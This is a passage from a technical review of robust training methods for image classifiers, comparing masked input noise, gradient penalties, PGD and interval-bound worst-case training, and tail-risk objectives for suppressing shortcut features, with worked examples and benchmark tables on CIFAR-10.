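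Under those conditions, the Avg-Ex objective for one example becomes

$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell(x)+\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i m_i^2\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 .$$

This is ordinary training with a gradient penalty of strength ασ²/2 on the masked pixels. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) proves a closely related result, that noise restricted to directions along a curved surface on which the data lie penalises only the part of the gradient along those directions. A mask of zeros and ones likewise restricts the noise, but to the masked pixels.

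The formula also shows that this penalty is weak. The clean loss has a weight of 1 + α, so the penalty's relative strength is ασ²/(2(1 + α)), which stays below σ²/2 however large α becomes. With σ = 0.03, the smallest value that Heo and colleagues tried, that limit is 0.00045. For their explicit gradient penalty, they tried weights from 1 to 1,000. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the explicit penalty applies to an importance score with its own units, but the gap is wide. Strengthening the noise penalty requires a larger σ, which makes the approximation less accurate.

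Rifai and colleagues provide some evidence that the two methods perform alike when noise is small. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, without masks, and got their best results with a noise standard deviation of about 0.1.

| Test error | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.70% | 4.85% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
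| Both | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.60% |

The second and third rows are almost the same on all three datasets. But two networks can make the same number of errors and still compute different functions, and using both methods improves the results further, which suggests that neither fully replaces the other.

### A worked example

For example, a skin classifier might have two input features, u for how benign the lesion looks and v for whether a patch is present. Its output is f = au + bv, and the target for a benign image is y = 1. One benign training image has u = v = 1, so any weights with a + b = 1 fit it exactly. The ERM loss on this image is therefore the same for a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 as for a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

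The mask marks v as irrelevant, and σ = 0.3. For the network with b = 0.8, the formula gives a mean noisy loss of ½ × 0.09 × 0.64 = 0.0288. A direct calculation gives the same value. If the noise raises or lowers v by exactly one standard deviation, the output becomes 1.24 or 0.76, and the loss is ½ × 0.24² = 0.0288 either way. The mean loss is 0.0018 for the network with b = 0.2, a sixteenth as much, and zero for b = 0. Avg-Ex therefore favours the network that ignores the patch, although all three have a clean loss of zero.

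The formula is exact here for every σ because the output is linear in v. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) states the general rule that adding noise to the inputs of a linear regression is exactly equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights. The mask limits that penalty to the weights of the marked features.

When the fit is poor, the neglected part can reverse the effect. Suppose that the output is 0.8 when it should be 1, and that its slope with respect to v is zero and its second derivative is 5. The clean loss is 0.020. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the output whichever way v moves, usually bringing it closer to the correct value, and the mean noisy loss is 0.016. For this image, the network therefore gets a lower noisy loss by responding to the patch than by ignoring it. Rifai and colleagues warn that the extra term may encourage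 strong curvature when predictions are too high or too low on average.

### Confident predictions weaken the penalty

With cross-entropy, the penalty has an additional factor. Let s be the score that a two-class network converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Bishop's argument carries over, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i m_i^2\,p(1-p)\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 .$$

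The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network's predicted probability p is 0.5, and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The same sensitivity to the patch therefore adds about 25 times less to the average loss when the network classifies an image with 99 per cent confidence. Wager and colleagues point out that noise in logistic regression, the linear version of such a classifier, encourages both small weights and confident predictions.

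Under a mask, these two incentives can work against each other. The weights on the lesion receive no penalty, so training can increase them, which makes the network more confident and reduces the penalty on the patch weights without making those weights smaller. A patch that always predicts the correct label in training also makes the network confident by itself. A penalty applied directly to the slope of the score would lack the factor p(1 − p), so it would not shrink as confidence grows.

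The approximation exaggerates how much the penalty fades as confidence grows. Wager and colleagues compared it with the exact penalty for logistic regression and found it generally accurate, but too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. For example, with a patch weight of 4 and σ = 0.5, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 2. The approximate penalty is then 0.50 at p = 0.5, where the exact one is 0.37, and 0.020 at p = 0.99, where the exact one is 0.043. At p = 0.99, some of the larger noise draws lower the score enough to make the network much less confident, and the approximation misses this because it uses only the curvature at the original image.

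### When the noise is no longer small

Heo and colleagues chose σ from 0.03, 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2. At the upper end of that range, derivatives measured at the training image say little about the places the noise reaches. Two networks that depend entirely on the patch illustrate this. Let v be 0 or 1 in every training image, with the label equal to v. The first network outputs v itself. The second outputs 1 if v is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both fit the training data perfectly, and their mean squared-error losses under noise are:

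| σ | Output equal to v | Output jumps at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00045 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.154 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.201 |

For the second network, every derivative at v = 0 and v = 1 is zero, so the expansion gives a penalty of zero at every σ, and an explicit gradient penalty would be zero at any weight. Noise with σ = 0.03 doesn't reveal the dependence either, because v would have to move by almost 17 standard deviations to cross the jump. With σ = 0.3, about one draw in twenty crosses it, and the dependence shows up in the loss. Rifai and colleagues illustrate this problem with gradient penalties by describing a spike with a flat tip, where a zero slope at a training point guarantees nothing beyond an infinitesimal distance from it. Large noise can therefore reveal a dependence that a gradient penalty misses, even though small noise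 acts much like that penalty.

The noise also produces images unlike any that the network will meet. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 2 pushes a mid-grey pixel outside that range about 80 per cent of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary Gaussian noise almost always moves an example off the surface on which realistic data lie, creating unlikely or uninformative examples. In a skin photograph, the noise turns the masked region into static, whereas the change that matters is replacing a patch with plain skin. A network could learn to rely on the lesion when it detects static and on the patch when the patch is intact. Both terms of the objective would then be low, so minimising them would not rule this out. The problem gets worse as more pixels are masked, because independent draws seldom change them all in the same direction.

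*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses input noise and a gradient penalty separately instead of treating them as equivalent. Strong enough noise suppresses the data-aligned components of the training gradient relative to the rest, whereas the penalty adds a data-aligned component of its own. The analysis covers noise on the whole input. With masked noise, the suppression might be confined to the marked region, where it would be desirable.

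### The neglected second derivative

Bishop's argument applies to the best possible network, but training starts far from it, and the factor f − y is not small until the network fits the labels. Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the part Bishop neglects matters in modern networks. They added noise to the weights instead of the input, which gives mathematics of the same form, and trained an ImageNet classifier in three ways: with the noise itself, with a penalty on the full curvature, and with a penalty on only the part Bishop retains. Penalizing only the retained part improved accuracy by 1.6 per cent. The other two methods, which include the neglected part, improved it little. If the neglected part had been negligible, all three should have performed alike.

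How far this carries over to masked input noise is uncertain, partly because many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network is piecewise linear in the pixels, so ∂²f/∂xᵢ² is zero at almost every training image, even when the fit is poor. The function bends only at the boundaries between linear pieces. An expansion at a single point does not capture these boundaries, so the neglected part is zero in the formula but still affects the loss when the noise is large enough to cross a boundary.

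Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, found a simpler picture when they added noise to the input and to every hidden layer, but not to the output layer. Let Jₖ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the values in layer k, with layer 0 as the input, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The noise adds the penalty

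$$\frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_k^{\top} H J_k\big)$$

plus a remainder made up of higher derivatives. For squared error, H is the identity matrix, and each term is half of σₖ² times the sum of the squared derivatives. For cross-entropy, H depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the label, and the penalty is never negative. Masked input noise keeps only the term for k = 0, with each column of J₀ multiplied by the mask value of its pixel.

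Camuto and colleagues measured the remainder in six-layer networks to see whether it matters. The penalty exceeded the remainder at all 250 random starting points, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. When they trained networks on photographs of house numbers with the explicit penalty instead of noise, the test loss followed nearly the same course as it did with noise. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result of Dauphin and colleagues, because Camuto and colleagues measured the remainder only at the start of training, in small networks, whereas the ImageNet classifiers trained for 300 epochs and had noise in their weights.

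The penalty discourages functions that oscillate rapidly, most strongly in the layers near the output. A mask is hard to extend to those layers because it marks pixels, and a unit deep in an image network combines pixels from a large part of the picture, often from both sides of the mask's edge. Adding noise to such a unit would penalise the model for using the lesion as well as the patch.

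## Worst-case training and why the average falls short of it

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex estimate the worst loss instead of the mean, PGD-Ex from below and IBP-Ex from above.

### Searching for a damaging perturbation

PGD-Ex starts with a perturbation inside the budget, either zero or a random one, and repeats the update

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\kappa,\kappa]}\Big(\varepsilon+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\varepsilon\,\ell(f(x+\varepsilon\odot m;\theta),y)\big)\Big).$$

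The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every masked pixel gets brighter or darker by the same step η, whichever would raise the loss. Clipping, the "projection" in the method's name, then returns any entry outside the budget to the nearest limit. Unmasked pixels have a gradient of zero and never change. After the last step, the program holds the perturbation fixed and trains the network on the perturbed image as it would on any other.

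The four-pixel image from before has brightness (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) and mask (0, 0, 1, 1), with κ = 0.3 and η = 0.1. If the loss rises with the brightness of the third pixel and falls with that of the fourth, three steps take the third pixel to 0.8 and the fourth to 0.6, and clipping keeps them there. In a neural network, the gradient's signs can change between steps, so the search can end at a lower peak.

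To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points are, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Even halfway between two peaks, the loss was considerably higher than at a random point. This is good evidence that gradient searches find much worse perturbations than random draws do, at least for changes to the whole image that are too small for people to notice. The experiments did not cover the much larger perturbations that masked training may allow.

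The search is also not guaranteed to find the worst case. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive method found a perturbation within the same limit of 0.1 per pixel that made the network classify the image as a 2.

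A flat loss can stop the search. In the earlier example of a network whose output jumps when the patch feature v passes 0.5, PGD-Ex would never move if it started from the clean image, even though random noise can push v past 0.5. Random starts help if the budget is large enough. With v = 0 and κ = 1, a quarter of them land beyond the jump.

### Bounding the loss instead

IBP-Ex avoids the search by tracking ranges of values. Each input pixel gets the interval from x − κm to x + κm, which has no width where the mask is 0. The method then computes an interval for every unit in the next layer, and so on up to the class scores, or logits. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, the interval's midpoint μ and half-width r become

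$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

IBP-Ex computes the loss from the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible scores of the others. Suppose a network gives "benign" 1.6 and "malignant" 1.0 on a clean benign image, and the intervals for those scores are 1.2 to 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.5. IBP-Ex uses 1.2 and 1.5, which give the correct class a probability of 0.43 and a loss of 0.85, compared with a loss of 0.44 on the clean image. No allowed change to the masked region can cause a higher loss. If the correct class's lowest score is still above the highest scores of the others, no such change can alter the network's answer.

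Computing the bound takes about as much computation as two forward passes, according to Gowal and colleagues. Including the pass on the clean image, IBP-Ex therefore needs about as much computation as Avg-Ex with two noise draws, and much less than seven-step PGD-Ex. However, the bound may be far too high.

This happens because the method bounds each unit separately and doesn't track how the units vary together. Let u again describe the lesion and v the patch, both equal to 1. Suppose one hidden unit computes u + v, another computes v, and the network subtracts the second from the first. Its output is u, which doesn't depend on the patch. With κ = 1 on v, the first unit ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. Subtracting these intervals gives an output between −1 and 3, although the true output is always 1. IBP-Ex would therefore penalise this network heavily for a dependence it doesn't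 have.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this slack by dividing the width of the narrowest correct interval by the width that IBP computes. This ratio, which they call tightness, is 1 for an exact bound and 0 in the example above. They prove that in linear networks with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with network depth. In a two-layer linear network, the bound is exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden units have the same sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in the overall input-output matrix can then be chosen freely.

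Training on the bound pushes networks towards such arrangements. Mao and colleagues found that it raised tightness almost to 1 but lowered ordinary accuracy. But in one setting of *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, the models with the best guaranteed accuracy had tightness close to 0. The most successful recent methods combine IBP with a gradient search or apply it only to a small part of the allowed region, which gives up the guarantee during training.

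A mask reduces this pressure because only the marked pixels start with an interval of nonzero width. If a patch always appeared in the same place, a fully connected network could set its first-layer weights on that patch to zero, which would make the bound exact. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it cannot ignore the patch this way without also ignoring the lesion.

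Applying the full bound from the start also makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with a budget of zero and raise it gradually. Their largest network, for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, had a guaranteed error rate of 93.87 per cent at a budget of only 1/255. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, and their own network for skin lesions has seven, four convolutional and three fully connected.

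### Coverage

Theorem 2 of Heo and colleagues relates how thorough robust training is to how much the model can still use the shortcut. It covers regression with two inputs, the second of which is the shortcut. The model is a Gaussian process, which starts from a probability distribution over smooth functions and updates it to fit the data.

An input is *covered* if training has brought its loss below a small threshold. The coverage quantity C is the largest distance from any possible input to the nearest covered one, measured along the shortcut axis, so a small C means thorough training. By the theorem, changing the shortcut feature alone can alter the output by at most 2C times a limit on the function's slope. The slope limit grows with how quickly functions from the starting distribution tend to vary, with the largest output, and with the greatest distance from the training data.

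If the shortcut runs from 0 to 1 and training covers all of it except the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, the input farthest from the covered range is at 0.5, so C is 0.2. If the slope is at most 0.5, the output can change by no more than 0.2. Better training can lower this limit by filling the gap, without making the function smoother everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty has to make it smoother everywhere, according to a companion theorem.

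The theorem takes C as given, though, and doesn't show how small any particular algorithm will make it. Its proof also treats covered inputs that differ only in the shortcut as having identical outputs, whereas a loss below the threshold only makes the outputs close. Most importantly, the theorem's setting has a single irrelevant feature. Random draws easily fill one axis, so even Avg-Ex would have good coverage there, but a patch of 400 pixels has 400 axes, and its allowed set has 2⁴⁰⁰ corners, or about 10¹²⁰.

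### The gap grows with the number of pixels

A linear score shows exactly how much random draws miss. Let the D masked pixels have weights w₁, …, w_D. A perturbation ε changes the score by the sum of wᵢεᵢ. The most damaging choice moves every pixel by κ in the direction that its weight makes harmful, while under Gaussian noise the changes partly cancel:

$$\text{worst shift}=\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{D}|w_i|,\qquad \text{standard deviation under noise}=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D}w_i^2}.$$

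Suppose κ = σ. If only one weight is nonzero, the worst shift equals the typical shift under noise. If all D weights have the same size w, the worst shift is κDw and the typical shift is σ√D w, so their ratio is √D. For a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, D = 400 and the ratio is 20. With weights of 0.01 and κ = σ = 0.3, the worst shift is 1.2 and the typical shift is 0.06. If the loss is half the squared error and the example is perfectly fitted, the worst loss is 0.72 and the mean loss under noise is 0.0018, so the ratio of the losses is D.

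Darkening or brightening the whole patch by 0.3 produces the worst shift in this example. This requires no attacker, since many pixels do change together when plain skin replaces a coloured patch. Avg-Ex could match the shift by raising σ to 6, but brightness only runs from 0 to 1, so a neural network's input would then be mostly noise. Adding the same random number to every masked pixel would also help, because it makes the standard deviation σ times the absolute value of the summed weights, here 1.2. However, this would miss a striped shortcut whose positive and negative weights cancel, and Avg-Ex doesn't do it anyway, because it draws noise independently for each pixel.

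Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove a related result for linear classifiers. A perturbation's length is the square root of its summed squares. For each example, they compare the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the answer with the greatest length at which random perturbations change it no more than a chosen fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1 per cent, the random length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the shortest, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem holds however the weights are distributed, because an attacker limited in total length can concentrate the change on the most influential pixels.

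They checked the gap by training classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. For a linear classifier, the average lengths were 0.08 for targeted perturbations and 0.97 for random ones, a factor of 12. Two polynomial classifiers had factors of about 11 and 10, so the gap also occurs in nonlinear models. The theorem allows factors from about 9 to 30 for these 784-pixel images.

### Keeping the worst of many draws

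Drawing many noise vectors and training on the one with the highest loss falls far short of worst-case training. In the linear example, the largest of K shifts is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations. With 1,000 draws, this is a little over three standard deviations, or 0.19, which is less than a sixth of the worst shift of 1.2. A random draw reaches half of the worst shift about once in 10²³ attempts, and all of it about once in 4 × 10⁸⁸. The number of draws needed to reach the worst shift grows roughly as e^(D/2). Following the gradient reaches it in a few steps because the gradient gives the right direction for all 400 pixels at once.

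Measurements on neural networks show the same thing. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, tested an ordinary handwritten-digit network on 2,000 random perturbations of each image, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The mean loss was 0.043. Their results imply that the largest loss among the 2,000 draws, averaged over the images, was about 0.27. A gradient search within the same per-pixel limit reached 11.6. On small colour photographs, with 500 draws per image, the corresponding figures were 0.45, 1.2 and 18.1.

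### Many copies of one shortcut

The gap matters for training because a network can spread its use of a shortcut over many pixels. Heo and colleagues show this in their Proposition 1 with a linear model that must predict a number y from D + 1 inputs. The first D are decoys that equal y in the training data, and the mask marks them as irrelevant. The last is the true feature, which equals y plus natural noise of variance 1/P. (The paper writes K for P, but this K is not the number of noise draws.) ERM puts all the weight on the decoys, since they predict y perfectly.

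Let b be the decoys' total weight and 1 − b the weight of the true feature. The two add up to one, as they must when y varies widely, because any other sum would misjudge large values of y. Noise training does best to divide b evenly among the decoys. The added noise then contributes b²σ²/D to the mean squared error, and the natural noise contributes (1 − b)²/P. The sum is smallest when

$$b=\frac{D}{D+P\sigma^2}.$$

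With σ = 1 and D = P = 10, the decoys keep half the weight, and raising D to 1,000 increases their share to 0.99. Each extra decoy lets the model average away more of the added noise, but it can't average away the noise on the true feature because it has only one copy of that feature.

This calculation follows the proof in Heo and colleagues, which fits only the noisy inputs, although the Avg-Ex objective also includes the clean loss. On clean inputs the decoys are perfect, so restoring that term makes matters worse. The clean loss adds another (1 − b)²/P, and the noisy loss has weight α, which gives

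$$b=\frac{(1+\alpha)D}{(1+\alpha)D+\alpha P\sigma^2}.$$

For α = 1, σ = 1 and D = P = 10, the decoys now keep two thirds of the weight instead of half. As α grows, their share falls towards the value given by the first formula but never below it. Reducing the decoys' share to 0.1 with D = 1,000, P = 10 and α = 1 would require a σ of about 42.

Heo and colleagues present the proposition as a weakness of robustness-based methods in general, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding the maximum when many features are irrelevant. Their proof covers only Avg-Ex, however, and exact worst-case training behaves very differently in the same example. If the budget is κ per decoy, an attacker can shift the output by κb, whatever the number of decoys. Let n be the natural noise in the true feature. The attacker pushes in whichever direction n has already moved the prediction, so the worst squared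 error is

$$\big((1-b)\,|n|+\kappa b\big)^2 .$$

The mean of |n| is √(2/(πP)). Averaging over n and adding the clean loss gives the objective

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)(1-b)^2}{P}+2\alpha\kappa\, b(1-b)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi P}}+\alpha\kappa^2b^2 .$$

This function is convex in b, so its minimum lies at b = 0 if it does not fall as b starts to rise from zero. Setting the slope there to at least zero yields

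$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2P}} .$$

Above this threshold, which doesn't depend on D, worst-case training removes the decoys completely. For P = 10 and α = 1, the threshold is 0.79. The next table gives the decoys' total weight in that case.

| Decoys | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Worst case, κ = 0.5 | Noise, σ = 0.8 | Worst case, κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.374 | 0.238 | 0 |
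| 10 | 0.889 | 0.374 | 0.758 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.988 | 0.374 | 0.969 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.374 | 0.997 | 0 |

With a single decoy, the two methods differ little at 0.5, and most of the difference in the other rows comes from D. Worst-case training is also ineffective when the budget is small, and at κ = 0.3 the decoys keep 0.90 of the weight.

The example favours worst-case training because the maximum for a linear model is easy to calculate. In a deep network, PGD-Ex may miss the maximum, and IBP-Ex may overestimate it so much that the network loses accuracy. The decoys are also unusually redundant, since each one reveals the label perfectly. Decoy-MNIST comes close to this, because a colour that identifies the class fills half of every image. It is also the dataset where Heo and colleagues report their largest gains from adding a gradient penalty to worst-case training. Random noise would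 much more easily disrupt a shortcut that depends on a few isolated pixels.

### Objectives between the mean and the maximum

Several researchers have developed objectives that give more weight to high losses than the mean does, without depending entirely on the worst perturbation. They designed these objectives for noise on the whole input, but each could replace the average in Avg-Ex if the noise is drawn under a mask.

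Rice and colleagues use the L^q norm of the loss,

$$\Big(\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\ell(f(x+\varepsilon),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

For q = 1 this is the mean, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. They argue that the maximum may reflect perturbations too rare to matter much. For example, the worst Gaussian perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the image. They also argue that the mean can miss small regions of high loss that do matter.

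The *soft maximum* replaces powers with exponentials:

$$\frac1t\,\log \mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[e^{\,t\,\ell(f(x+\varepsilon),y)}\big].$$

A t near zero gives the mean and a large t approaches the maximum. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object that neither q nor t has a clear meaning, so a user has little basis for choosing their values. They propose a tolerance ρ instead. Their objective is the lowest value that the loss exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations. With ρ = 0.05, the network may fail on up to 5 per cent of them without penalty.

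This objective is hard to minimise directly, so in practice they minimise the mean of the worst fraction ρ of losses, which is never lower. Finance calls it conditional value at risk. The earlier example, with a loss of 0.1 on 99 per cent of draws and 5 on the rest, separates the objectives:

| Objective | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | | 0.15 |
| L^q norm | q = 2 | 0.51 |
| L^q norm | q = 10 | 3.15 |
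| Soft maximum | t = 1 | 0.95 |
| Soft maximum | t = 10 | 4.54 |
| Tolerance | ρ = 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tail average | ρ = 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Maximum | | 5.00 |

The high loss does not affect the tolerance objective because it occurs on fewer than 5 per cent of draws. The tail average includes it, along with enough ordinary losses to make up 5 per cent of draws.

To compute the tail average, the algorithm of Robey and colleagues uses the formula

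$$\min_a\Big\{a+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\max(\ell(f(x+\varepsilon),y)-a,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For each image, the training algorithm draws M perturbations and measures their losses. If more than a fraction ρ of the losses exceed the threshold a, it raises a, and otherwise it lowers it. After T rounds, it updates the network using only the draws whose loss is above the threshold. The search for a is convex for any network, unlike the search for the worst perturbation.

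The soft maximum needs only the K random draws of Avg-Ex, but its gradients become unstable at large t. In the example with t = 10, a draw with a loss of 5 gets about 10²¹ times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1, so a single draw determines the step. The tail average needs T × M forward passes, plus backward passes for the draws it keeps. Robey and colleagues describe this as considerably less demanding than training on attacks, but that depends on keeping T and M small or running the draws in parallel.

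The L^q norm takes the most computation to estimate when q is large, because random draws rarely hit the losses that dominate it. Rice and colleagues therefore use gradients to guide the sampling, starting with random perturbations and gradually shifting towards those with higher losses. This takes L gradient steps for each of m samples. At q = 1,000, it raised the estimate for the ordinary digit network from 0.27 to 4.5, still well below the 11.6 reached under attack. They also trained digit networks with this norm, using 50 evaluations per image. Networks trained with guided sampling had a loss of 1.6 under attack, compared with 3.5 for random draws and 0.27 for training on attacks. They found the amount of computation a serious obstacle on colour photographs.

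For two overlapping Gaussian clusters of data, Robey and colleagues prove that requiring robustness to all but a fixed fraction of perturbations adds error, relative to the best ordinary classifier, that shrinks as 1/√d with the number of inputs d. If no failures are tolerated, the extra error need not shrink. They offer this as a way out of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. But robustness adds little error here because random perturbations hardly move a linear score in high dimensions, and for the same reason Avg-Ex fails to remove a shortcut spread over many pixels. In the 400-pixel patch, the worst 1 per cent of random shifts in the score average 2.7 standard deviations, or 0.16, while the worst possible shift is 1.2.

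Models trained on these objectives therefore also rely on the decoys. A linear model that uses only the decoys has a squared error under noise of order σ²/D, and when D is large, a fixed q, t or ρ changes only the constant factor. Any weight on the true feature adds at least (1 − b)²/P, so the decoys' share must approach one as D grows. With D = 1,000, P = 10, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the tail average is 0.008 for a model that uses only the decoys and 0.1 for a model that uses only the true feature.

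*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also notes that tail-based training has had limited success against ordinary attacks. Its method still aims for robustness to most perturbations, but finds damaging ones with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient of the loss while adding random noise at each step. It then reweights the samples to correct for the bias this search introduces. Like the guided sampler of Rice and colleagues, it uses gradients to reach perturbations that independent draws would almost never produce, so it loses some of the simplicity that lets Avg-Ex run with little compute.

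## Noise-trained models under attack on the whole image

The linear examples suggest that training on independent noise should protect a network well against random noise but hardly at all against a perturbation chosen by an attacker. Most experiments that test this use no mask, so both noise and attacks may change every pixel. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a comparison of this kind, covering 229 trained models, seven image datasets, ten network architectures and 13 training methods.

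Their noise training replaces each image with a single noisy copy, while Avg-Ex also keeps the clean image. The noise is uniform, Gaussian or Laplace. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The budget is 8/255 per colour value, or about 0.03, on every dataset except handwritten digits. Uniform noise of that size has a standard deviation of 0.018, less than the smallest σ that Heo and colleagues tried under a mask.

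Zhang and colleagues measure robustness to random noise by drawing 100 perturbations of each test image at each of several sizes, up to about four times the training budget. They also run three kinds of attack within the training budget: PGD, the usual gradient search; the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which tries to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's; and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

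### Seven ways to train one network

The table compares methods of training ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The noise columns give the percentage of images classified correctly without noise that the network still classifies correctly with noise. The attack columns give accuracy on all test images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | Seconds per epoch |
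|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32 | 99.41 | 85.32 | – | – | – |
| Tail average | 89.91 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 33.45 | 0.00 | 61 |
| PGD training | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 49.46 | 49.18 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 48.43 | 47.06 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 46.53 | 47.39 | 160 |

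The Gaussian figures come from a comparison of noise types that includes no attacks or timings. Like uniform noise, Gaussian noise needs one draw per image, so an epoch should take about as long. The tail average is the objective of Robey and colleagues, here with 20 draws per image. KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities most, then trains on it with the ordinary loss. AT-PR runs several gradient searches and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of errors.

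Training on uniform noise lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and adds no measurable time. The network keeps 70 per cent of its correct answers under the largest noise, up from 47, but it still fails on practically every image under attack. PGD training takes ten times as long and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, but the resulting network withstands the attacks on about half of the images. It also keeps more of its correct answers under random noise than the networks trained on noise. Zhang and colleagues describe this robustness to noise as a benefit that attack training brings without extra effort.

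This is to be expected within the training budget, since a network that withstands the worst perturbation also withstands every random one. The advantage extends to noise four times as large because random noise shifts a network's score far less than a worst-case perturbation does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a linear score gives each of them the same weight w, uniform noise of up to 0.12 usually shifts the score by about 3.8w, while the worst perturbation within 8/255 shifts it by 96w. Training against perturbations within 8/255 therefore prepares the network for a shift 25 times as large as the one the larger noise usually causes.

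The tail average does well against PGD but fails completely against C&W. Both attacks are allowed to make the same changes, so damaging perturbations exist for essentially every image, and PGD fails to find them for a third of the images. With only ten steps it misses more, and accuracy is 41.79 per cent. Testing with a single gradient attack can therefore make a noise-type method look much more robust than it is.

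### Which images the score counts

The benchmark's noise score leaves out images that the network misclassifies without noise. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that robustness means little when the original answer is wrong. But the exclusion favours attack-trained networks, because they make more mistakes on clean images and the score doesn't count those mistakes. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under noise, excluding the few it gets right only with noise.

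| Training method | No noise | Up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Tail average | 89.9 | 88.7 | 78.9 | 61.4 |
| PGD training | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 82.9 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

By this count, Gaussian noise training beats every form of attack training in the table at 0.03 and 0.08. At 0.12 it matches PGD training, while KL-PGD and AT-PR score about three points higher. If random noise is the only concern and stays moderate, noise training is more accurate and takes less compute. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' tentative hypothesis that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random noise.

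Training on Gaussian noise outperforms training on uniform noise by a wide margin, but this may be because the Gaussian noise is larger rather than because of the shape of its distribution. Every network in the comparison of noise types, including the one trained on clean images, loses more accuracy under Gaussian test noise than under uniform noise of the same nominal size, so the Gaussian noise is probably larger on average in both training and testing.

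Larger networks are more robust to noise even without noise training. ViT-Large is a transformer with 307 million parameters that was trained on other images before CIFAR-10. With ERM, it keeps 88.07 per cent of its correct answers under noise of up to 0.12, compared with 47.07 for ResNet-18. Noise training raises this to only 90.92. AutoAttack still reduces both versions to zero, while PGD training achieves 43.05 per cent but takes 950 seconds per epoch instead of 82.

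### The gap between training and test images

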